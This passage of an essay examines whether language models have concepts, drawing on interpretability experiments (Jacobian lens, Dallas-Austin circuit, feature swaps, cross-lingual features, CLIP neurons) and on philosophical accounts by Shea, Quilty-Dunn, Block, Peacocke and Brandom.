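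To measure the result, they first needed a direction for each word. They recorded the activations just before the model answered a request such as "Tell me about aquariums", and subtracted the average for 100 other words:

v = h(aquariums) − average of h(other words)

They then compared this direction with the activations h at each token of the copied sentence, using the cosine similarity

(h · v) / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)

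which is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Directions for other unrelated words provided a baseline.

In all nine models, the similarity was above the baseline when the model was told to think about the word, and lower when it was told not to. In most models, it was still above the baseline in the second case. In Claude Opus 4.1, the most recent of the nine, the similarity fell back to the baseline by the last layer, so the model represented aquariums without being about to write the word. In the Claude 3 models, the similarity stayed high through the last layer.

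Promising a reward or threatening a punishment for thinking about the word worked much like the direct instructions. Sentences such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums" produced a much smaller difference, or none, so the effect wasn't simply due to positive and negative wording.

These experiments are still a weak test of stimulus independence because the word "aquariums" was in the prompt. Attention heads routinely carry earlier words forward, and the instruction might only have marked this word as one to carry. The researchers themselves suggest a mechanism like this, which perhaps developed for cases where a user asks the model to talk about a topic. Keeping a word active for longer requires much less than forming new thoughts with it.

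Gurnee and colleagues' experiments partly overcome this problem. They used a method called the Jacobian lens, which estimates what an activation vector inclines the model to say, now or later in the text. Leaving out a normalising step, the lens gives each token in the model's vocabulary a score:

scores = U J h

Here J is a table of how small changes at one layer affect the last layer, averaged over a thousand texts, and U is the table the model uses to turn last-layer activations into token scores. Averaging picks out what the model could generally put into words, instead of what it is about to output in one text.

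Researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the highest-scoring word at several layers was "orange", which wasn't in the prompt. When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared at the middle layers and "seven" at later ones, though the copied sentence showed no sign of the calculation. The model had to compute both numbers, so it can't have simply carried them forward from the prompt.

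Over many trials, the target concept almost never appeared without an instruction. It appeared in a substantial share of trials when the model was told to think about it, generally more often in larger models, and in fewer trials when the model was told to ignore it. But merely mentioning a concept could activate it almost as strongly as asking the model to focus on it. Much of the effect therefore comes from the prompt, and the difference between focusing and ignoring is better evidence of control than the activation itself.

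Another comparison kept the passage fixed and changed only the question before it. When asked for the next word, Sonnet 4.5 correctly gave an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared among the top words in the lens. When the model was asked for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" appeared at three places in the passage. The same passage therefore activated a representation of ADJECTIVE, or something like one, only when the task required it. This is good evidence that the representation was not a fixed response to the passage, though the question was also part of the input. None of these experiments shows a model taking up a topic without any prompting, as the strong reading would require.

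### Concepts as labels in working memory

In *Concepts at the Interface*, Nicholas Shea describes a concept as a label in working memory, the short-term store that people use for deliberate thought. A thinker can combine the label with others without recalling everything she knows about what it stands for, but she can also use it to retrieve that information when she needs it.

In *Distinctively Human*, Fisher illustrates this with the concept LAVENDER. From the premise that lavender is a purple plant, you can infer that some plants are purple without picturing anything. If you are deciding whether to plant some by your front door, you can also imagine how it would look there and how the bees would sound as you leave the house. The same concept plugs into your systems for vision, hearing and movement, which play out the scene. You can decide from the scene without first turning it into premises.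 Shea calls this "plug and play".

Fisher argues that language models fail this test because they can't see, smell or pick lavender, and so can't simulate doing so. She adds that they seem to have no long-term store of knowledge about lavender either, and only produce likely continuations of text.

The claim about memory is hard to accept, since models can recall facts that aren't in their prompts. Gurnee and colleagues also found representations that give access to several stored facts, much as Shea's labels do. They swapped the direction for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the same swap made the model give China's for all three. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps produced the answer for the swapped-in concept in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked best for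 countries and poorly for numbers, so not every concept seems to have a label that the lens can find.

Fisher's point about the senses is stronger, at least for models that handle only text. But someone who has never been able to smell can still have the concept LAVENDER, so no particular sense can be necessary. Fisher would have to say that having a concept requires at least one sensory or motor system, and it isn't obvious why a system that represents other kinds of information wouldn't be enough.

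In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea agrees that current models can't run the simulations people do. But he suggests that a model which has learned from text how similar colours are might have a special-purpose system for colour, in which it could run simulations of a sort. He also doesn't think plug and play has to be a condition for having concepts. "Concept" is a theoretical term, and one could define it to require everything involved in human deliberation, or only the ability to combine representations for any purpose. The less demanding definition would include young children, some computer systems and perhaps some animals, even though they wouldn't get all the benefits that people get from concepts.

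This answer shifts the dispute away from which systems the word "concept" applies to and toward what each ability explains. It is also compatible with most of what Fisher wanted, because Shea still sees a deep difference between human thought and that of current chatbots.

### Whether the condition is necessary

Quilty-Dunn (2020), in *Concepts and predication from perception to cognition*, rejects stimulus independence as a requirement for being a concept. In his view, concepts are symbols, and abilities such as inference result from operations on them. He argues that if concepts explain these abilities, having the abilities can't also be what makes something a concept.

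Quilty-Dunn also builds on Peacocke's point, which Camp accepts, that injury or trauma can block a thought without destroying the concept. He questions whether the obstacle has to be a malfunction. Suppose a creature can recognise dogs but has too little working memory to keep DOG active once the dog has gone. If a memory chip would let it think about absent dogs straight away, it seems to have had the concept already, since the chip contains nothing about dogs. Quilty-Dunn concludes that having a concept is having the right kind of symbol in storage, even if the creature can never retrieve it.

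A defender of Camp could reply that the chip turns a potential concept into an actual one. Quilty-Dunn considers a compromise in which the symbol must be usable away from the stimulus under the right conditions, including a suitable memory. But he points out that this gives up much of the appeal of Camp's approach, which ties concepts to what a creature can actually do.

Language models have something like the chip, because they can use their written reasoning as extra memory. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten most active lens directions at each token, Sonnet 4.5 got much worse at answering maths problems directly, but its performance fell considerably less when it wrote out its working. The model had apparently kept the ability to solve the problems but lost a place to hold the intermediate steps. Camp's defender could still object that the written steps are new stimuli, even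 though the model produced them.

Even Quilty-Dunn requires more than storage for a feature to be a concept. The symbol must also have the right format, with separate parts for an object and for what the thinker attributes to it, as in "this is a fish". A picture of a fish doesn't qualify, because the same patch represents both the fish and its colour. By this standard, a "bridge" feature that is active only when the text mentions a bridge could still be a concept, provided the network can attach it to one object and not another. The binding experiments are therefore more relevant than what the model does with aquariums.

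## Inferential role and multi-step reasoning circuits

For Quilty-Dunn, inference is something thinkers do with concepts they already have. Inferential-role accounts instead hold that a representation is the concept TEXAS partly because of the inferences it takes part in, such as the one from "Dallas is in Texas" to "Dallas is in the United States". If these accounts are right, researchers could not show that a "Texas" feature is a concept just by listing the texts that activate it. They would also have to find out how the network uses the feature.

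### Causal roles, compelling inferences and norms

These accounts differ in how much they require. The least demanding kind, which Ned Block (1997) sets out in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, requires only a causal role. According to conceptual role semantics, the meaning of a representation is its role in the agent's perception, thought and decision-making. This role includes what the representation would have caused in other circumstances, but not effects unrelated to its content, such as a happy thought's effect on the immune system. The way students learn physics gives the view some support. They learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together, by using them to solve problems, because these words have no definitions in simpler terms.

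On this account, a "Texas" feature would need the right causes and effects among the network's other states, including in situations that don't normally arise. Interventions are a good way to test this because they create such situations.

Christopher Peacocke asks for more. He picks out particular inferences for each concept and specifies how the thinker must make them. For AND, they are:

- from p and q, infer p AND q
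- from p AND q, infer p
- from p AND q, infer q

To have the concept AND, a thinker must find these inferences primitively compelling, and must do so because they have these forms. She finds them "primitively compelling" if she accepts them without deriving them from anything else or needing anything else to justify them.

Suppose a network has a feature C that joins two claims, p and q. If C means AND, the network should infer p from "p C q", but not "p C q" from p alone. If C means OR, it should infer "p C q" from p, but not p from "p C q". It should also do this for claims it has never encountered, since otherwise it would be responding to particular sentences rather than their form. A list of texts that activate C might not settle whether C means AND or OR, because a text that makes both claims true also makes both "p AND q" and "p OR q" true. Writing a list of inferences like Peacocke's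 is much harder for TEXAS, because people can be wrong about almost anything to do with Texas and still be thinking about it.

Brandom's account concerns what people ought to infer. Someone who asserts that Dallas is in Texas is committed to its being in the United States, whether or not she draws that conclusion. Others can ask what entitles her to the claim, and while she stands by it she isn't entitled to say that Dallas is in Oklahoma. Having the concept means taking part in a practice in which people hold one another to such commitments, which Brandom's parrot doesn't do. No feature could meet this condition by itself, since its causes and effects determine only what the network will do. At most, a feature could help a model keep track of its commitments.

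One reason to bring in norms is that actual causal roles include mistakes. Block discusses a person who gives 5 as the sum of 57 and 65. She may have made an error, or she may use "+" to mean a function that matches addition except for those two numbers. Both hypotheses fit her answer, just as the frog's state could represent flies or flies-or-bees. A causal-role account needs a way to distinguish the transitions that make up the concept from errors, and Block acknowledges that its supporters don't agree on how to do this.

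### What a model could learn from text

The best-known application of conceptual role semantics to language models is Piantadosi and Hill's *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022). They were responding to Bender and Koller's story of an octopus that learns to use the word "coconut" by eavesdropping on people's conversations. The octopus couldn't pick out a coconut because it has never come across one, so Bender and Koller conclude that it doesn't know what the word means.

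Piantadosi and Hill reply that meaning often doesn't depend on reference. People understand "aphid-sized accordion", although no such accordion exists. A country could issue postage stamps made of glass, or stamps larger than a house for very large parcels. These would still be stamps, because people would pay for them and attach them to letters or parcels for delivery. STAMP therefore gets its meaning from its relations to PAYMENT, LETTER and DELIVERY, and a model could learn such relations from text, because people who had these concepts wrote the text.

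They add that nobody can tell from a model's architecture, training data or objective whether it has learned them. One has to examine how the model's internal states relate to each other, which makes interpretability more important on their view than on most others.

Much of the evidence from inside models in 2022 was about similarity. For example, the distances between a model's representations of colours resemble how far apart people perceive the colours to be. But two representations can be close together without the model inferring one from the other. RED is close to ORANGE, yet "it is red" does not imply "it is orange". Evidence that one representation leads to another as the model solves a problem would much better support the claim that representations have inferential roles.

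### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues looked for such evidence by having Claude 3.5 Haiku complete the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model outputs "Austin". It could reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have learned to output "Austin" in sentences like this one.

They used the same replacement model as in their work on planned rhymes, and traced which of its features contributed to the answer. They then sorted the features by hand into groups with similar meanings. The main connections between the groups were these:

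1. The "Dallas" features, with some help from features for the word "state", activate the "Texas" features.
2. The "capital" features activate a group that makes the model more likely to name some capital or other, which the researchers call "say a capital".
3. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features together promote "Austin", partly directly and partly through a group of "say Austin" features.
4. The "Dallas" features also promote "say Austin" directly, without going through Texas.

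The last connection is a shortcut, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a direct association between the two cities. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes like this on almost every prompt they examined.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by intervening on Claude itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became less active, while the "say a capital" features hardly changed. The model then named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

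For the most important test, they gave the model a similar sentence about Oakland and recorded which "California" features it activated. They then went back to the sentence about Dallas, suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" in its place. The model answered "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues did the same with features from four other prompts:

| Features that replaced "Texas" | City in the original prompt | New answer | Probability |
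|---|---|---|---|
| "California" | Oakland | Sacramento | 97% |
| "Georgia" | Savannah | Atlanta | 78% |
| "British Columbia" | Vancouver | Victoria | 92% |
| "China" | Shanghai | Beijing | 66% |
| "Byzantine Empire" | Thessaloniki | Constantinople | 93% |

The intermediate features therefore affect the answer themselves. The "California" features had the same effect in a sentence about Dallas as in one about Oakland, so the later steps used the state and not just the city. The Byzantine result is especially hard to explain by memory of similar sentences, because people rarely write about Dallas and Constantinople together. But the features for the three places outside the United States needed much stronger activation than those for the two states, perhaps because they fit less naturally into a process that the sentence had set up for states.

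### The same premise with different conclusions

In all of these swaps, the final answer was a capital. An inferential role is much broader, since many other things follow from a city's being in Texas. To test whether a representation contributes the same thing to different inferences, researchers have to keep the swap the same and change the question. The earlier France-to-China swap did this with partial success, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a more revealing case.

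Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and asked questions about it. While the model processed each question, they swapped the Jacobian lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model then answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. When asked for the currency before the euro, it answered the franc instead of the peseta. The same change in one premise led to several appropriate conclusions, as we would expect of a concept on an inferential-role account.

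But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it kept writing fluent Spanish despite the swap. It could also still detect a French sentence in the middle. The model must therefore have used other representations of the language for writing and reading, which the swap left unchanged. We would look for the concept SPANISH in different places depending on whether we identified it with whatever the model used to write Spanish or whatever it used to draw conclusions about Spanish.

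Gurnee and colleagues also tested 50 questions with an unspoken middle step, such as how many legs a web-spinning animal has. Swapping the unspoken "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across all 50 questions, such swaps produced the right new answer in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The "spider" direction may have contained some of the direction for "8", so that the swap inserted the answer rather than a premise. To check this, the researchers swapped the middle step and the answer separately at different layers. Swapping the middle step had its effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, as expected if the model uses the middle step to compute the answer.

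These results also complicate the use of probes. The researchers used average activations to build a direction for each middle step, then split it into a part that the Jacobian lens could capture and a remainder. The lens part explained only 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer to match the new step in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. The remainder's rate fell to 6% when the researchers prevented it from affecting the lens part in later layers. So a probe for CHINA could be accurate while reading mostly information that plays little part in the model's reasoning about China.

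### When hidden reasoning fails

Models often fail questions like these even when they have learned both facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews evidence that a model can correctly retrieve the entity linking the two facts and then fail to use it in later layers. A probe could detect a representation of Texas in such a model's activations even though that representation had no effect on the answer. On an inferential-role account, the representation would lack part of the role that makes something the concept TEXAS, at least on that occasion.

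A model can also answer a two-step question correctly without using the intermediate step. If "Dallas" and "Austin" often occur in the same documents, a model could learn to connect them without using Texas. To avoid this, Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) instead fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. So a model can do some hidden reasoning that it can't have memorised, but learning a fact doesn't guarantee that it can use the fact in every relevant inference.

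Language models can fail at two-step reasoning even when the prompt contains the facts they need. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on as many as a trillion tokens of text. It then gave them three people's birth years, told them that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked when one of the others was born. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. Only the largest transformers did better, at about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage.

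Larger commercial models do much better. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, wrote questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died, and required models to answer immediately. The questions combined facts that are unlikely to occur together, and guessing the commonest answer would succeed less than 5% of the time. The best results were:

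| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance with four steps. There is a small risk that Gemini's figures are much too high, because its reasoning can't be switched off and Greenblatt had to rely on the service to report when the model had used it. Newer models have replaced all three and, given the trend, would probably score higher.

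Part of the difficulty of multi-step questions is unrelated to the facts involved. When Greenblatt had Gemini 3 Pro process the numbers from 1 to 300 before answering, its score on two-step questions rose from 46% to 60%. The numbers contain no facts relevant to the questions, so processing them presumably helped by giving the model more room to compute. When the prompt contained tables with all the necessary facts and repeated both the tables and the question, Opus 4.5 answered all the two-step and three-step questions correctly. The failure of the 8-billion-parameter models therefore does not reflect a limit on language models in general.

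Millière and Buckner warn against concluding from every failure that a model lacks the underlying ability, since other factors can interfere with performance. A model that can't directly name the capital of the state containing Dallas may succeed if it first writes "Dallas is in Texas". People also use paper for arithmetic they can't do in their heads, and nobody concludes that they lack the concept of multiplication. Conceptual role semantics is about a representation's role in the whole system, so there is no obvious reason to count only internal steps. But if the model reaches the right answer only by writing "Texas", that is evidence about the written word's role, and the case for identifying the internal feature with the concept is weaker.

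### Association and inference

Thinking of salt makes many people think of pepper, but they don't infer anything about pepper from salt. A critic could say that the Dallas circuit works the same way, with "Dallas" activating "Texas" and "Texas" activating "Austin", so that the model outputs "Austin" by association rather than inference.

The swaps don't rule this out. Suppose "Texas" adds 2 points to every city in Texas, "California" adds 2 to every city in California, and "say a capital" adds 2 to every capital. The network says whichever city has the highest score:

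| | Austin | Houston | Sacramento | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" and "say a capital" | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| "California" and "say a capital" | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

This network gives the right answer before and after the swap, but it only adds up associations and doesn't represent that a particular city is the capital of a particular state.

A model that relied only on associations would do worse if two answers of the right type were both closely associated with the middle step. For example, researchers could ask for the father of the king who married Anne Boleyn, and then for that king's son. Both answers, Henry VII and Edward VI, are kings closely associated with Henry VIII. If replacing Henry VIII with another king in the middle step changed the answers to that king's father and son, the model would have to be using the relation as well as the associations.

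Arithmetic is difficult to explain in this way. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in one step, Gurnee and colleagues found that the top-ranked token in the lens was first 21, then 42, then 49. These are the exact results of the three operations, in order. Other hidden reasoning may be less orderly, though, and *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether models generally work through steps one after another across their layers.

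Brandom could accept all of this and still deny that the model infers anything. A pocket calculator also goes from 21 to 42 to 49, and it doesn't have any reasons. For Brandom, the model must treat one claim as a reason for another. If a user explained that they meant the smaller city of Dallas in Georgia, a model that treated its first answer as a conclusion should withdraw "Austin", say "Atlanta", and change its other answers that depended on the city being in Texas. A model that relied on the shortcut might keep saying "Austin".

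Passing such a test would be good evidence that the model's answers respond to reasons. It might still not satisfy Brandom, who thinks a commitment is something that people can hold a speaker to, not just a disposition to revise. Beckmann and Queloz mention a more lenient view, on which other people need only be able to assess someone's use of a concept as correct or incorrect. Models plausibly meet this condition, since developers and users often correct them. But a calculator that its owner returns for giving wrong sums meets it too, so reasoning must require more than being open to assessment.

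### One circuit and the rest of the role

Even if the Dallas circuit performs an inference, it is only one of the many that involve TEXAS. The circuit doesn't show whether the same features would lead the model to conclude that Dallas is in the United States, that it is not in Oklahoma, or that Texan law applies there. "Texas" in the circuit was a group of features, each with a narrower subject. One responded to law and government in Texas, which hardly matters for naming the capital but could be essential for a legal question. The features that together played the role of TEXAS in this circuit might not be the ones that play it elsewhere.

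Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose the published examples from these successes. The replacement model also copies the original's attention patterns, so the graph can't show why the model moved information from one word to another. The swaps are stronger evidence than the graph because the researchers made them in Claude itself and the answers changed as predicted. But we can't infer from these successes how many other features have an equally clear role.

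Even if researchers could trace every inference a model makes, they would still have to decide how many of those inferences it must share with us to have our concept. Holists hold that all of them count. Fodor objected that no two people would then share a concept, and the same would be true of a person and a model.

Holism also makes it hard to explain how people change their minds. Block's *Holism, Mental and Semantic* gives the example of someone who believes that Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon and later rejects this. Rejecting the sentence changes which inferences she draws from it, so on a strict holist view, it no longer means what it did when she believed it. Likewise, fine-tuning a model on a single new fact about Texas would replace its concept TEXAS with a new one.

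One could count only some of the inferences, but few people agree on which ones. Block points out that the lack of a sharp line doesn't force anyone to count them all, just as the lack of a sharp line between bald and hairy people doesn't make everyone bald. He also describes a suggestion by the philosopher David Lewis that a thinker need only accept most of the inferences. Suppose the three that matter for TEXAS are:

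- if a city is in Texas, it is in the United States
- if a city is in Texas, it is not in Oklahoma
- if a city is the capital of Texas, it is Austin

A tourist who thinks the capital is Houston accepts the first two inferences, while a model might accept only the first and third. Under this lenient standard, both would have the concept TEXAS and could disagree about its capital. But the tourist's two inferences are just as true of New Mexico, so with only three inferences on the list, nothing would show which state she had in mind.

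Another option is to replace sameness of meaning with similarity. A model's concept could then be like ours to some degree, and the degree could be higher in geography than in law. This seems a reasonable description of current models, but Block concedes that nobody has said exactly what the dimensions of similarity are. The success rate of swaps can't measure similarity by itself, because a swap can fail either because the model doesn't make the inference or because the direction the researchers changed wasn't quite the one the model uses.

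### Whether a role fixes reference

Two representations can have the same role inside a thinker and still stand for different things. Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers, which people there call "water", has a different chemical composition. People on Twin Earth seem to think about a different substance than we do when they use the word "water", though everything inside their heads works the same way.

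If people on both planets had written exactly the same texts, training a language model on either set with the same settings and random numbers would produce the same weights. The model's "water" feature would therefore take part in the same inferences. If the feature refers to our water when the texts come from our planet and to the other substance when they come from the other planet, something outside the network must determine what it refers to.

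Block describes two ways to deal with this. A two-factor theory combines an internal role with a separate account of reference, such as a causal one. A "long-arm" theory extends the role into the world, so that the role includes a concept's connections with rivers and taps. On either theory, the "Texas" feature could have the right internal role for TEXAS, but whether it refers to Texas would remain open. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even inference-based accounts have to ground meanings in some interaction with the world.

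Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, which may be important for WATER but not for JUSTICE. People had a meaningful concept of water long before they knew its chemical composition, and learning the composition enriched it. Similarly, a model without reference could still have some of our concepts in a poorer form.

Others think a model's words can refer to things because of how people use those words. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having perceived it, because they belong to a community that has long used the name. Models learn from that community's writing, so their words may refer to the same things.

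Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject both replies. They argue that words have a literal meaning only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that models lack them. On their view, if someone says that a bat is stuck in the window, only her intention settles whether she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. But conceptual roles also seem able to settle some ambiguities of this kind. A model that had been writing about caves could have an "animal" feature active when it wrote "bat", and would then write about wings, not cricket. Experiments could test whether that feature determined which conclusions the model drew. However, no experiment on the feature's role could show that it refers to bats on Earth rather than to whatever people on Twin Earth call "bats".

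## Features shared across languages and across text and images

The English name "Golden Gate Bridge", the Chinese name 金门大桥 and a photograph of the bridge look nothing alike. If one feature responds to all three, it seems to represent the bridge itself and not a particular way of writing or showing it. The argument runs as follows:

1. A thing's names in different languages and its pictures have no surface form in common.
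2. Some features respond to one thing in all these forms, and respond strongly to little else.
3. So these features do not track a surface form.
4. A representation that tracks something whatever its surface form is abstract, as concepts are.

*Are Concepts Different from Words?*, Bau Lab's introduction to a course on interpretability, defends a similar view. It describes the concepts in a network as invariants, meaning structures whose functional role stays the same when the language or phrasing changes. This is a stricter standard than the one in the argument above, because a feature could respond to the bridge in every language but play a different role in each.

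### Neurons that read labels

CLIP, which OpenAI announced in 2021, consists of an image network and a text network. OpenAI trained them together on pictures and captions from the internet so that a picture and its caption would have similar vectors. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined single neurons near the end of the image network. One responded to photographs of Spider-Man, comic-book drawings of him and a picture of the word "spider". By contrast, a face neuron in an older image network responded to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings of faces or to text.

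The neurons also responded, more weakly, to associated things. A Barack Obama neuron fired for Michelle Obama, and a "morning" neuron fired for pictures of breakfast. Goh and colleagues therefore compare the neurons to topics and warn that calling them "concept neurons" could lead people to read too much into them.

Because the neurons respond similarly to a word and a picture of what it names, adding text to an image can make CLIP misclassify it. CLIP's top guess for one photograph was "Chihuahua", but after researchers printed the word "pizza" on it eight times, CLIP gave "pizza" a probability of 83.7%. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* calls this a typographic attack and measures its success on 1,000 photographs. Adding the word "trash" changed the top answer to "waste container" 95.4% of the time, "shark" changed it to "great white shark" 62.2% of the time, and a row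 of dollar signs changed it to "piggy bank" 36.4% of the time. The added text changed only 7 or 8% of the pixels. OpenAI found that handwritten labels on real objects often worked too.

Someone with the concept PIZZA knows that the word "pizza" isn't a pizza. People make a milder version of CLIP's mistake in the Stroop effect, where they are slower and less accurate at naming the colour of a word that spells a different colour. But they can slow down and usually get it right, whereas CLIP can't take longer over a harder picture and had a very high error rate on the same task. The mistake may not come from the neurons, though. If a neuron represents the topic of pizza, it should fire at the word, and the error is in treating that topic as the object in the photograph.

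### From the bridge feature to the antonym circuit

The "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to photographs of the bridge, although Templeton and colleagues trained their SAE only on text. The SAE therefore could not have learned to link the photographs with the text, so Claude's activations for the two must already point partly in the same direction. Other features respond both to examples of something and to discussion of it, such as code with a security flaw and an essay about security flaws. These features are very abstract, but like CLIP's neurons, they do not distinguish a thing from discussion of it.

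"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025), which traced the Dallas circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, also examined how the model gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In each language, features for smallness and features for antonyms together activated features for largeness. A separate set of features tracked the language of the prompt and determined whether the model wrote "large", "grand" or "大". Of the 27 features in the parts of the circuit that looked multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only ten were influential enough to appear in the simplified graphs for all three.

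The researchers then changed each part separately:

- When they replaced the antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the question.
- When they replaced the "small" features with "hot" features, also from an English prompt, it gave the opposite of "hot" in that language.
- When they replaced the features for the prompt's language, it gave the opposite of "small" in the new language.

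The synonym features had to be about four times as active as normal before the answer changed, and this threshold was similar in all three languages. As with other strong interventions, this result is better evidence of what the features can do than of what they ordinarily do.

To find out how common such features are, the same researchers recorded which features were active on paragraphs and on their translations. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers. In the first and last layers, which process input words and produce output words, most features were specific to one language. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, and the difference was especially large for the English-Chinese and French-Chinese pairs, whose languages don't share a writing system.

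Grammatical categories such as the past tense are a useful test because they can't be shown in a picture and languages mark them in very different ways. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Bogdanov and Huang, 2026) cites earlier work that found SAE features for grammatical categories across languages and used interventions to check that they affected the output. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found evidence that models use the same circuit in English and Chinese when the two languages share a grammatical process.

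### The "eye" feature

The feature that responds to eyes in prose, typed faces and drawing code comes from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), which presents its results as preliminary, like findings shared at a lab meeting. The typed faces were ASCII art, pictures made of typed characters. The drawing code was SVG, which describes shapes, such as a black circle with a certain position and radius. The researchers removed any comments that identified what a drawing showed.

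The feature depends on context, so it isn't simply detecting @ signs or circles. The character @ doesn't activate it on its own, but does when the preceding lines have drawn the top of a head. In SVG code, a small circle activates it only after a larger circle has drawn the face. When the researchers moved the line for an eye to the top of the file, the feature stopped responding to it.

The features' mistakes are also understandable. In the code for a drawing of a dog, the ears and nose activated the "eye" feature to some extent. When the researchers moved the code for the mouth away from the code for the eyes, a "mouth" feature responded most strongly to the dog's red collar, a rounded rectangle that could easily have been a mouth in another picture. Anthropic compares these mistakes to people seeing faces in clouds.

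To test whether such features also affect what the model draws, the researchers steered features that were active on ordinary sentences about smiling while the model drew a face. Lowering a "smile" feature produced a frown, in both SVG and ASCII, and a smaller change produced a straight mouth. But features that lead the model to write about smiles worked better for steering than features that respond when it reads about them. If reading and writing about smiles involve different features, no single feature covers everything the model can do with smiles.

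These results show that a feature can respond to a picture encoded as text as well as to a description in words. They are not evidence that features are shared between text and vision, because ASCII art and SVG are still text.

### Measurements from 2026

Serbian is convenient for separating meaning from appearance because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a simple rule converts one into the other. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, gave Gemma 3 models the same sentences in both scripts, which the models split into entirely different tokens. To compare the sets of active features A and B, Karne used the Jaccard index:

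J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index of two texts is the number of features active on both divided by the number active on at least one. If two sentences each activate 15 features and share 8, the index is 8/22, or about 0.36.

The index of overlap between active features averaged 0.58 for the same sentence in two scripts, 0.54 for paraphrases within one script, and 0.28 for unrelated sentences. Changing the script therefore altered the active features slightly less than paraphrasing did. From the smallest model (270 million parameters) to the largest (27 billion), the overlap between scripts rose from 0.50 to 0.65 and the overlap between unrelated sentences fell from about 0.42 to 0.21, so the active features in larger models depended more on meaning and less on script.

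A larger study, Karne's *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), compared English sentences with their Russian paraphrases. The index averaged 0.39 for these pairs, against 0.13 for unrelated sentences. Karne then selected features that fired on both sentences in a pair and whose labels described a subject, such as "political leaders". The table shows how often these features in Gemma 3 27B, a 62-layer model, failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence.

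| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

In the later layer, the features failed to fire on Serbian about four times as often as on English, and they failed more often on Serbian in Cyrillic script than in Latin script. The two Serbian versions contain the same words, so a fully abstract feature would respond identically to both. Karne suggests that the features work best on the forms most common in training text, where Serbian Cyrillic is rare. As with feature absorption, a different feature may have fired instead, so the model may still have represented the subject.

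*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the first of these studies. Verma and colleagues found that Hindi in its own script and Hindi in Latin letters activated almost completely different units, and that the units for Latin-script Hindi barely overlapped with those for English. But they had deliberately chosen units that respond mainly to one language. Such units help the model keep languages apart, so they are a poor place to look for shared meaning. The Latin-script Hindi was also produced by a conversion program and may be unfamiliar to the models, whereas Serbs use both Cyrillic and Latin letters. When Verma and colleagues intervened on the models, the output depended most on units that were unaffected by changes in surface form.

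### A bundle of separate detectors

A shared feature might be just a disjunction, with separate detectors for a thing's English name, its Chinese name and pictures of it, all connected to the same unit. Some neurons in CLIP look like this. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which are linked mainly by their spelling rather than by an abstract concept.

In one sense, every shared feature has to start from a disjunction, because the shapes of "bridge" and "桥" have nothing in common that a single early detector could use to pick out both. People also need different skills to read English, read Chinese and recognise a bridge by sight. The objection is interesting only if the detectors stay separate in a way that limits what the network can do.

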